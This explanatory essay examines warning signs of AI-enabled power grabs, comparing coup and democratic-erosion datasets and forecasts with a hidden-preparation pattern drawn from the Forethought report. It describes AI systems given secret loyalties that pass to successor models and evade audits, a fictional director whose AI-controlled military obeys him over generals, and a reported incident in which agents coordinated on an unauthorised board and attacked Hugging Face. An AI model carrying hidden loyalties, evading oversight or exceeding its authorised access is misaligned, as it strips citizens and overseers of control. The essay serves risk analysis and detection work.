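# Warning signs of AI-enabled power grabs that are prepared in secret and carried out suddenly

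## Three ways a small group can take power, and what AI adds

A power grab is a move by one person or a small group to take control of a country and escape the courts, elections, legislatures and rivals that would normally restrain them. Political scientists know two forms well. In a coup, people who usually belong to the state seize executive power suddenly and illegally. In democratic erosion, people who already hold office gradually weaken the checks on their power, mostly by legal means. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now worry about a third form, in which a group secretly builds up control over AI systems that a state relies on, then uses it all at once. No takeover of this third kind is on record, so current understanding of it comes from hypothetical scenarios, experiments on AI models and analogies with older cases.

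### Coups and democratic erosion

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They count it as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, though they concede this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions, and revolts that don't target the chief executive. For example, when some Nepalese police rose against their officers over poor food rations, it was a mutiny because they did not try to remove the prime minister.

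Two recent events in Niger, one a clear case and the other doubtful, show how the definition works. In July 2023 a military coup ousted President Mohamed Bazoum and brought Abdourahamane Tiani to power. On 29 August 2026 soldiers attacked the airport in the capital, and fighting broke out near the presidency. The soldiers had taken state television by mid-morning, according to sources in TimesLIVE's *Mutinous soldiers attack airport, presidency in Niger capital, sources say* (2026), though Reuters, which supplied the story, could not verify this. Arab News' *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* reports that the state broadcaster later showed dozens of captured soldiers. Powell and Thyne have tentatively recorded the episode as a coup attempt in their data. Whether that is correct depends on whether the soldiers meant to remove Tiani.

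Coups can succeed with very few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, mentions sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Tom Davidson explains this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to make everyone believe that the coup has already won by capturing a radio station, announcing that the generals are with them, and occupying a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the coup succeeds because people believe it has. Most of the army may dislike the new rulers and still do nothing, since no soldier knows what the others think. But the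 plotters depend on that passivity and can't be sure of it in advance.

Erosion is gradual and does not require such a gamble. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) reports that since the Cold War, open-ended coups have declined while "executive aggrandizement", the piecemeal growth of a leader's powers, has increased. Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the usual example of this aggrandizement. According to the Lowy Institute, his government put economic and regulatory pressure on media outlets instead of jailing journalists, and in 2023 it set up an office with powers to investigate organisations that received foreign money. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023, according to EPICENTER's *Autocracy Playbook* (2026).

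Orbán lost the April 2026 election, when the opposition Tisza party won nearly 70 per cent of the seats in parliament (Chatham House, *Hungary election*, 2026). Tisza won under electoral rules that Orbán's own party had designed to keep itself in power (Végh, *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, 2026). Erosion takes years and happens largely in public, so opponents have time to organise and can sometimes stop it.

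### Hidden preparation, then sudden use

The third pattern begins with a long phase, like erosion, and ends abruptly, like a coup. In the first phase, hidden preparation, a group builds up control that others do not notice.

In the third pattern, the group hides the fact that it has control, so the official chain of command looks intact until the day it fails. Ordinary coup plotters mostly hide an agreement, since the battalions already exist and everyone knows who commands them. Davidson and colleagues describe a small hypothetical example. An army comes to rely on one AI system for strategic advice because it is better than its competitors. A few officers, the only ones with clearance for the most advanced hacking tools, break into it. On the chosen day, they use it to tell all military personnel that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The system plays the same role as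 the radio station in Singh's account, but it reaches each soldier privately and each of them already trusts it.

This third pattern is an analyst's category with no settled name, and nobody has compiled a dataset of cases. Coups have several datasets, including those of Powell and Thyne and of the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. Erosion has the yearly country scores behind the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) and the event records that the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2022) defines. Even writers on AI and power tend to pass over the third pattern. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, sort the ways of gaining superior access to AI into gradual, rapid and instantaneous, and they put both hacking and planted loyalties under "instantaneous". That label describes the moment of seizure but leaves out the months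 or years of secret preparation that might come before it.

### Some vocabulary for AI systems

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models and their successors. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In training, developers run the model on large amounts of text and other examples and adjust the weights until its output improves. Further training can change the model's style, skills or willingness to refuse a request. Developers and their customers can also steer a finished model with system instructions, a text that the model receives before the user's words and that the user often never sees. Deployment means making the model available to users. An update is any later change to a deployed system's weights, instructions, rules or permissions.

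Two features of AI matter for power. Changing the loyalty of a human army requires persuading or replacing many people, whereas a change to an AI model's weights reaches every copy that loads them. Nobody can read a model's loyalties directly from its weights, so testers have to infer them from its behaviour or from partial clues about its inner workings.

Developers also use their models internally before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 and released in June. Employees may also work with versions that have few safety restrictions. A gap of a few months would matter much more if AI began to do AI research. Davidson's personal forecast is a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after full automation of that research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates.

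### The three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which they say is far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They also expect such AI to be plentiful. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company might command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI by then uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion brain-equivalents. The result depends mostly on that assumption, but even the low end would be a workforce larger than most armies.

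The first of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is singular loyalty: AI systems that openly obey one leader or a small group. Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders. A leader who replaces them with obedient machines no longer faces that restraint. Davidson and colleagues do not think this will happen by default, since there will be pressure to make AI follow the law, but they worry about how that pressure might fail. A head of state has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, and in a crisis few people will insist on drafting an AI's instructions carefully. For example, developers might train a military robot to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances the robot will then carry out an illegal order that makes a coup possible, even though nobody intended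 one.

In the covert version, secret loyalty, an AI system seems to serve its institution but has been deliberately made to serve another person's interests. A compromised model can spread its loyalty by helping to build its successors, whereas human spies have to be recruited one at a time. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed, because it took too much technical work. Automated research would remove the colleagues who might notice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has since reported low overall detection of narrow secret loyalties that researchers built into test models. These are much more limited than the loyalty the Forethought report describes, in which a system pursues its principal's interests flexibly in any situation. The danger depends largely on whether detection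 can keep pace. Davidson and colleagues grant that detection will improve too, but fear that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the developer or less access to the training data.

The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which could help a small group take power even if the army uses no AI. The group could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons while everyone else has only weaker systems. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, faster progress for whoever is ahead, and government centralisation may leave only one or a few projects at the frontier. Within a project, the leaders may keep the best systems to themselves once they no longer need human researchers. They also report evidence against the first of these. A dataset of the costliest models includes four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards,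 and latecomers can copy a frontier result fairly cheaply a year or two later. They judge these trends weaker than the ones that push towards concentration, but this is a forecast about an industry, and a reader could reasonably disagree.

The factors also reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI researchers can plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access to a superior AI adviser helps a leader work out how. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that controlling 10 per cent of the AI systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Those systems would act like Singh's passive majority, except that a developer could make them passive beforehand. If they actively resisted an illegal seizure instead, the plotter would lose this advantage.

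### Project Prometheus

The Forethought report combines the three factors in a short fictional scenario. The scenario is useful because its hidden phase has a fairly definite beginning and end.

In the story, the United States government brings all frontier AI development and computing power under one authority in 2030, Project Prometheus, to build superintelligence for national security. It appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead the project, with very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, an example of singular loyalty. Nothing suggests that he hides this, but it leaves fewer and fewer people able to see what he does next.

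As superintelligence approaches, Reeves becomes afraid that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. The hidden phase begins when he gives the order, which only machines receive. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty to its successor. Security testers examine the systems rigorously but don't find the hidden loyalty, since no outside organisation has comparable AI. The military then publicly deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly answer to Reeves.

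The president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals discover they cannot countermand his orders. This ends the hidden phase. Reeves declares himself head of state.

One could argue for an earlier starting point, when the researchers are replaced, but Reeves has no plan at that stage. Davidson and colleagues stress that people who end up seizing power need not have set out to do so; the most likely ones first want something much more modest. An observer in the early years could therefore have found a dangerous arrangement before any conspiracy existed. The scenario also needs a good deal to go wrong at once: a single project, a single supplier for the military, and testers who cannot keep up. It illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how likely that mechanism is.

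### Power grab or ordinary influence

Many people gain influence through AI without grabbing power. Stead and Hobbs set a stricter standard for what they call extreme power concentration. They define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even against resistance. Concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, they do so, and the result becomes too entrenched for anyone to meaningfully contest or reverse.

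A software company with a dominant product and good lobbyists may meet the first condition to some degree, but being rich is not enough to meet the second. Reeves meets both. The story ends too early to show whether Reeves meets the third, though the Forethought report gives a reason to expect it: strikes and disobedience lose their force against a ruler whose workers and soldiers are machines. By contrast, voters could still remove Orbán's government after sixteen years.

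This definition of a power grab is too broad in one way, since it would include a company that came to dominate the economy without seizing power. It is also too narrow, because a junta that falls after a month has still carried out a coup. The definition clearly identifies the outcome that makes a power grab worth fearing, but it can't help much with detection. Disempowerment and entrenchment come after the sudden act, so only the first condition can be observed while preparation is still hidden.

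### Risk factors, warning signs and proof

A risk factor makes a power grab easier, whether or not anyone is attempting one. Reeves's sweeping authority is a risk factor from his first day in office, even if he is scrupulous. A warning sign is an observation that is more likely if someone is preparing a grab than if nobody is. Suppose the project changes how it trains its models, an oversight committee asks why, and Reeves refuses to explain, though he easily could. His refusal is a warning sign because a director with something to hide would refuse more often than an honest one, who might still refuse out of irritation or a habit of secrecy. Proof, such as a record of the order or a demonstration that the drones obey Reeves over their commanders, settles the matter.

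The same fact can be a risk factor in one setting and a warning sign in another, often depending on whether anyone has given a good reason for it. Treating a warning sign as proof is also dangerous. Powell and Thyne note that governments often have an incentive to invent or exaggerate coup plots to justify repression, and an accusation about hidden loyalties in an AI system would be even harder to refute than one about a meeting of colonels.

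Four possible warning signs fit the hidden phase of a story like Reeves's: unexplained concentration of update authority (the practical ability to change a deployed system), a lack of openness about training changes, increasingly exclusive integration with one supplier's AI, and privileged access that its holder keeps in reserve.

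## What existing warning lists for coups and democratic erosion watch

Scholars, aid agencies and investors look for signs of a takeover, so a new sign is useful only if it adds to the ones they track. Coup researchers mostly estimate how likely an attempt is in each country over the coming month or year, while researchers who study democratic erosion mostly measure how far a country's institutions have already weakened. A third, much newer kind of list covers AI systems that governments already use.

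### Which events coup forecasters count

Most forecasters rely on Powell and Thyne's record of past coups. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events between 1950 and 2006 and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They rejected about 800, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened and 167, mostly plots or rumours, that involved no open attempt to take control. They also dropped 52 self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers, because nobody was trying to unseat the leader. Their final list had 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

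The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, by contrast, includes conspiracies that never reached the stage of an attempt. They make up 281 of the 1,161 events in its current version, which covers 1945 to early 2026. The project can list a conspiracy only after someone has exposed or alleged it, so even this broader list provides little information about plots that stayed secret.

### How a forecast works

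Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, published risk estimates for 161 countries using a typical method. Each row of their data covers one country in one year and records whether a coup attempt took place, along with the country's characteristics, mostly from the year before. Using data from 1960 to 2006, they fitted a lasso regression, which discards predictors that add little, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They fitted both models separately for successful and failed coups, averaged the two models' predictions for each outcome, and calculated the chance of at least one of the two outcomes happening. They tested the result on data from 2007 to 2016, which they had kept out of the fitting.

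Their predictors include how long the leader has held power, whether the leader came in irregularly, the type of regime, national income, economic growth, infant mortality and the number of coups in the past ten years. They also use phone ownership and internet access, on the theory that plotters find it harder to control the story when everyone can communicate. According to the technical account, Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017), they did not use the size or budget of the military, the number of rival security organisations, or the timing of elections, because the data are patchy or awkward to code. Infighting among officers would be very useful to forecasters but is hard to measure. Missing data also removed about 30 per cent of the coup attempts since 1960, many of them in newly independent states where coups were most likely.

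Later work agrees on much of this. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility*, put the average probability of at least one coup at 28 per cent for the poorest fifth of countries and under 5 per cent for the richest. About 92 per cent of coups since 1950 took place in autocracies. They found that weak growth, high inflation and insecurity raise the risk most where poverty, exclusion and poor governance already exist. Ward and Beger had used random forests to predict coups seven years earlier, although Cebotari and colleagues call their paper the first to apply machine learning to the task.

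A student project, LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, ranks the causes differently. Across 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, the military's influence in government was more than six times as important as the next predictor, while growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak on their own. The two rankings may not conflict. The students think economic decline raises coup risk mainly by damaging institutions, so a model that already includes the state of institutions would leave less for the economy to explain. They also found that stronger judicial limits on the executive are associated with higher coup risk. They suggest that rulers in such countries use the courts as weapons, but this is a guess.

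Annual data are too coarse to estimate risk for the next month. One Earth Future (2021), a non-profit organisation, maintained a monthly dataset called Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance, or REIGN. It has a row for each leader in each month, more than 130,000 by April 2019, with the leader's characteristics and the schedule and results of elections. The organisation's forecasting project, CoupCast, used such data to produce monthly risk estimates. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* described CoupCast as perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime change. One Earth Future transferred CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and the public estimates in the original REIGN files stop in August of that year. Jonathan Powell, of Powell and Thyne, took over as director and planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

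### How well the forecasts do

Coup attempts are rare, so they are hard to predict and forecasts of them are easy to overrate. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports Beger and Ward's test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. Only 18 country-years, or 1.2 per cent, contained an attempt. That percentage is the base rate, meaning how common attempts are before any particular evidence is considered.

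They score the forecasts in two ways. The first is the area under the ROC curve, which compares a model's hits with its false alarms. It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen country-year with an attempt above a randomly chosen one without. A coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and theirs scored 0.81, which is good for ranking countries.

The score is less reassuring for anyone who has to act on an alarm. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends precision and recall for rare events. Recall is the share of real events that the model flagged. Precision is the share of flags that a real event followed:

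precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Unlike the ROC curve, neither measure counts the many cases where nothing happened in a country and the model correctly raised no alarm. Beger and Ward's forecasts scored 0.047 on the area under the precision-recall curve, while a random forecast would score about 0.012, the base rate. Their forecasts are roughly four times better than chance, but most of their alarms are still false.

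An invented example with realistic numbers helps reconcile the two scores. Eighteen attempts at a rate of 1.2 per cent imply about 1,500 country-years. Suppose a forecaster flags the 300 riskiest and catches 12 of the 18 attempts. She has caught two thirds of the attempts by flagging a fifth of the country-years, but 288 of her 300 warnings were false.

This is why the published probabilities look so low. Burundi headed Ward and Beger's list for 2017 with 12 per cent. The United States had 2 per cent, higher than most rich democracies, partly because its infant mortality is higher. When they tested their method on the period before Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, Turkey ranked 26th for risk of any coup attempt and 11th for risk of a failed one, though it had not stood out the year before. That is a respectable result, but they ran the test after the coup attempt, and a government could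 hardly have treated all 25 countries above Turkey as emergencies.

The base rate of coups also changes over time. Ward and Beger forecast about five attempts for 2017 but thought this was probably too high, since coups had been getting rarer. Cebotari and colleagues then counted 15 coups and attempts between 2020 and 2023, all but one in sub-Saharan Africa, after an average of three a year in the 2010s. They report that their model gave a high probability to most of these. How much this shows about the model's accuracy depends on how many other countries also scored high but had no coup or attempt.

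Human forecasters face the same problem. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa*, a crowd of 69 forecasters put the chance at 28 per cent for a period in which an elite unit took power in Madagascar. That one coup can't show that 28 per cent was a bad estimate.

The LSE students suggest comparing a country with its own past as well as with other countries. Haiti's estimated risk in 2024 was low on their scale but far above its own average, and they say a coup followed within weeks. They chose this example knowing the outcome, so it is only suggestive. Their models entirely missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The students attribute these misses to the models' reliance on structural conditions, which don't reflect rhetoric or the decay of electoral norms.

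### Signs in the last weeks before a coup

None of these models identifies which event on a given day should alarm an observer, and Ward and Beger say this about their own model. Cebotari and colleagues deliberately leave out immediate triggers because they consider them close to random. They give the example of Niger in July 2023, where the dismissal of the head of the presidential guard is said to have set off the coup.

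Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968), a handbook written from the plotter's side, comes closer. Luttwak names circumstances that weaken a government: a long and severe economic crisis, a lost or endless war, and chronic instability under many competing parties. He also explains that plotters must work out which military units could reach the capital in time to stop them, then approach the few officers or technicians whose cooperation would keep those units out of action. A security service can use the handbook to look for unusual contacts between such people, but it rarely publishes what it finds, so outsiders don't know how often these signs appear or turn out to be false.

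Troop movements are easier to see, but they come very late. When Mali's military rulers claimed to have foiled a coup on the night of 11 May 2022, observers were sceptical, partly because nobody had seen troops move that evening. *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, reports that CoupCast's estimates for that month showed a significant risk. But a high monthly estimate can't establish whether there was a real plot on a particular night.

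### Forms, behaviours and scores of erosion

Erosion leaves more evidence than a coup and gives observers more time. Bermeo's 2016 article distinguishes six forms of backsliding, including open-ended coups and executive aggrandizement. Two others, self-coups by elected leaders and blatant fraud on election day, have become less common. Promissory coups, whose leaders claim to be defending democracy and promise elections, have become more common. So has manipulating elections long before voting starts, for example by keeping opponents off the ballot, restricting their access to the media or rewriting electoral rules. Because Bermeo includes self-coups, the study of erosion covers sudden seizures of power by people already in office. Powell and Thyne's coup data, the most widely used, exclude them.

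Her forms describe changes that are already happening. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die* (2018), try to identify dangerous politicians earlier, ideally before they win office. They propose four behaviours:

- rejecting the democratic rules of the game, or showing only weak commitment to them
- denying that opponents are legitimate
- tolerating or encouraging violence
- being willing to curtail the civil liberties of opponents, including the media

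Levitsky and Ziblatt consider it cause for concern if a politician meets even one of the criteria. The test relies on speeches, interviews and public conduct, so it needs no special access. It also depends on judgement, and people who already dislike a politician will more readily decide that the criteria are met. Levitsky and Ziblatt offer the test as a guide for voters and party leaders, and it has no error rate comparable to those of the coup forecasts.

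The V-Dem Institute's scores are more systematic. Country experts answer detailed questions on topics such as the fairness of elections and the freedom of the press, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) uses one of these indices, the Electoral Democracy Index, to identify episodes of decline. An episode may start when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.1, because smaller changes could be noise or disagreement among the experts.

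This threshold makes detection more reliable but slower. Hungary's decline under Orbán, on V-Dem's related Liberal Democracy Index, averaged about 0.03 a year. At this pace a country takes around three years to lose 0.1. V-Dem also publishes its scores only once a year, after the year has ended. The delay matters less for slow erosion like Orbán's, which took more than a decade, and an episode can still be confirmed years before a democracy breaks down completely. But the rule dates the start of an episode in hindsight, and experts cannot score a change that has not yet affected any institution.

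### Six AI systems

The warning lists above predate current worries about AI and mostly don't cover them. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) start from the technology instead and examine which features of AI systems help authoritarian practices, and whether those features differ between democracies and autocracies.

They selected one system from each of six countries. Two come from countries that V-Dem's 2025 report classes as liberal democracies: Flock Safety's licence plate cameras in the United States and SlimmeCheck, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam. Two come from electoral democracies: police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The system from Russia, an electoral autocracy, is Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition payment system. The system from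 China, a closed autocracy, is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang.

For each system they followed ten stages, from the first idea through procurement, development, testing and oversight to its present state. They used public sources such as procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and investigative reporting. They then looked for features that support six characteristics of authoritarian rule, which they had drawn from the political science literature:

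- **Coercive capacity**, the executive's hold over force and other means of compulsion. They find features that expand it in every system but SlimmeCheck, often because the system links many databases.
- **Accountability erosion**, the weakening of oversight. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for example, exempts law enforcement and the security services.
- **Symbolic safeguards**, checks that exist mainly on paper. The Israeli military says analysts verify Lavender's targets, but investigative reports describe checks of about 20 seconds to see whether the target was male.
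- **Information control**, which includes invasive surveillance. The Xinjiang platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs.
- **Anticipatory repression**, or punishing people before they act. Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests reported arrests ahead of major holidays.
- **Boundary control**, the exclusion of particular groups. In tests SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged more applications from people without Dutch citizenship.

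Sania and colleagues expected the features to vary significantly by regime type but found no clear pattern. Centralised systems escape checks because few people can veto them, while fragmented ones such as Flock Safety's cameras do so because no one is clearly responsible. Sania and colleagues also stress that none of this requires highly capable AI. Only SlimmeCheck was formally ended, after audits for bias. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four are still expanding.

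Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that features supporting information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards appear in the American and Israeli ones. But the study covers only one system per country, and the systems have very different purposes, so it can't separate the effect of a regime from the effect of a product. It also records only features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work, so it can't show how dangerous a system is on balance. And with no comparison group of harmless systems, it can't show how often the same features appear where nothing goes wrong.

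Sania and colleagues found the least information on how developers had designed and tested the systems, which may be their most useful result for detecting hidden control. They found reasonably complete details of the model and its training data only for SlimmeCheck, and a city government had published those details voluntarily.

### The lists side by side

The last column of the table gives approximate lead times, inferred from how each list works. Nobody has measured them on a common set of cases.

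| List | What is observed | Who records it | How long before the event it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Open, illegal attempts to unseat the chief executive | Two political scientists, from news reports | Not before; the outcome is clear after seven days |
| Cline Center | Coups, attempts and exposed conspiracies | A university research centre | Only when a plot comes to light before the attempt |
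| Ward and Beger; Cebotari and colleagues | Income, regime type, past coups, leader's tenure, economic and political stress | Researchers, from national statistics and academic datasets | Conditions can last for decades; Ward and Beger forecast one year ahead |
| CoupCast with REIGN | Leaders' characteristics, elections, past instability | One Earth Future, later university researchers | About a month |
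| Luttwak's signs | Crisis or defeat; approaches to key officers | Historians for the first, security services for the second | Years for a crisis; perhaps days to months for approaches |
| Bermeo's forms | Kinds of attack on democratic institutions | Scholars, case by case | During the decline, often years before its worst point |
| Levitsky and Ziblatt's behaviours | Politicians' words and public conduct | Voters, journalists, party leaders | Possibly years, if the signs appear before the politician takes office |
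| V-Dem with Lührmann and Lindberg's rule | A fall of at least 0.1 in electoral democracy | Country experts, once a year | After erosion starts, often years before democracy breaks down |
| Sania and colleagues | Features of AI systems already in use or tested | Researchers, from public documents and leaks | Unknown; the study doesn't link features to a later takeover |

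## Why hidden preparation shows up on neither list

Nobody designed the existing lists to find a group that is secretly gaining control over a state's AI systems, but they might still find one by accident. The argument that they would not has four premises:

1. The signs of a coming coup are by-products of recruiting and coordinating armed people.
2. The signs of democratic erosion are by-products of changing public rules and removing officials.
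3. A group can build up control through AI systems with few recruits and no change in public rules.
4. The traces of that control lie in technical and commercial records, which neither coup researchers nor erosion researchers collect.

If these premises are true, hidden preparation through AI would appear on neither list. The premises about coups and erosion are mostly right but need some correction. The argument depends most on the premise about AI, which is partly a forecast.

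### What coup plotters have to do

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, describes the two older views that Singh rejects. Luttwak and others treat a coup as a battle, which the faster, better organised and more secretive side wins. Singh objects that both sides want to rule an intact country, so they avoid heavy fighting and the losers usually surrender or flee. Other scholars treat a coup as a violent election, which the side with more support among officers wins. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They joined the side that looked likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

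Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition: a situation in which everyone has an incentive to do what others are doing, and so chooses according to what they expect others to do. A simplified version, which is not Singh's own, shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose an officer will suffer a loss *a* if he opposes a coup that succeeds and a loss *b* if he joins one that fails. If he puts the chance of success at *p*, he does better to join when

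p > b / (a + b)

Under the formula, if the two losses are equally bad, he joins as soon as he thinks the coup will probably succeed, whatever his opinion of the plotters.

The plotters therefore need to raise everyone's estimate of *p* at the same time, so Singh advises them not to use broadcasts to justify themselves. He also finds that coups led by generals succeed more often, because generals have the connections to control what other officers hear. The Soviet coup of 1991 failed although the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence and cancelled their attack on the parliament.

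Singh explains why coups succeed or fail rather than how to detect them, but his account suggests where advance signs come from. Before they can announce a victory, plotters need some units to move and some senior officers to stand aside, so they have to sound people out. Each person they approach can refuse or report them. Orbach describes a society of mid-ranking Japanese officers that plotted two coups in the early 1930s and abandoned both when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. The generals could do this only because they knew of the plots beforehand.

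Most predictors in coup forecasts, such as poverty and past coups, describe places where plotters are more likely to find recruits and other soldiers are more likely to stand aside. Plotting doesn't produce these conditions, so a forecast built on them gives a country the same score whether or not anyone there is secretly preparing a power grab. It also gives the lowest scores to rich countries, many of which are well placed to run their governments on advanced AI. Coup forecasts would thus tend to direct attention away from the places where secret preparation for an AI-enabled power grab is most feasible.

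### Erosion has victims who notice

The premise about democratic erosion is slightly too narrow. V-Dem's experts can also consider economic pressure, like the pressure Orbán's government put on the media, because the targets notice it and complain. Erosion usually takes away somebody's job, licence or fair chance at an election, whereas hidden preparation can go on before anyone has lost anything.

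AI could also weaken checks on power while elections continue as before. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks that if machines fight, administer and generate the revenue, people could lose their influence even though they still vote. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought report, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that officials who might resist a power grab could lose their jobs to automation before it happens. Erosion researchers would notice a purge of judges or civil servants, but they might not treat the replacement of clerks with software as an attack on democracy.

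The scale of such automation is sometimes public. In April 2026 the United States government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across federal agencies, 70 per cent more than on the list from the last year of the Biden administration, according to an article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (Schneier 2026, in *Essays*). The list illustrates how much can change in a government without a new constitution or electoral law, though it is not evidence that anybody is preparing a power grab. A count of uses also can't show who is able to alter the systems.

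### How few people AI would require

Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something abhorrent on that scale has to find many people willing to help. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

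The best current evidence concerns AI research itself, because a group that wants to plant a secret loyalty has to change how a model is trained. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervise the work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that humans had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have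 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies made these measurements of their own products, and both benefit from seeming advanced. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a small independent check in which AI agents worked on unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

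For hidden preparation, the engineering may matter more than the judgement. Davidson and colleagues think the technical work involved made a secret loyalty hard to plant in 2025, and AI now does more of that work. But none of these measurements tests whether an AI system would carry out a covert change to its successor's training, and it might refuse or report the request. In October 2026 the evidence supports only a modest version of the premise, that fewer people need to take part in a given piece of AI development. A director could not yet dismiss the research staff and carry on.

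The group would also have to get its systems into the state without changing any public rules. Buying software is legal and seldom requires a rule change, but it can be slow. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objects that armies are notoriously slow to adopt new technology. Hadshar replies that this slowness worries her more, because an army that has bought little AI has not learned to vet it carefully, and competition with a rival could then force it to buy a great deal in a hurry. She also points out that only a small part of the army would need to be automated, because a small force can be enough for a coup.

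In Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the rebels seized a television station and announced their victory, as Singh would have recommended. But President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. A group that controlled one AI system would face the same difficulty if soldiers could check its claims elsewhere. It would have to control most of the channels that soldiers trust, or at least disrupt the others for a few hours.

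### Where the traces would be

Changing an AI system leaves records such as training data, logs of who had access to the model, test results and contracts. An incident in July 2026 shows that even detailed records help little if nobody examines them in time. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

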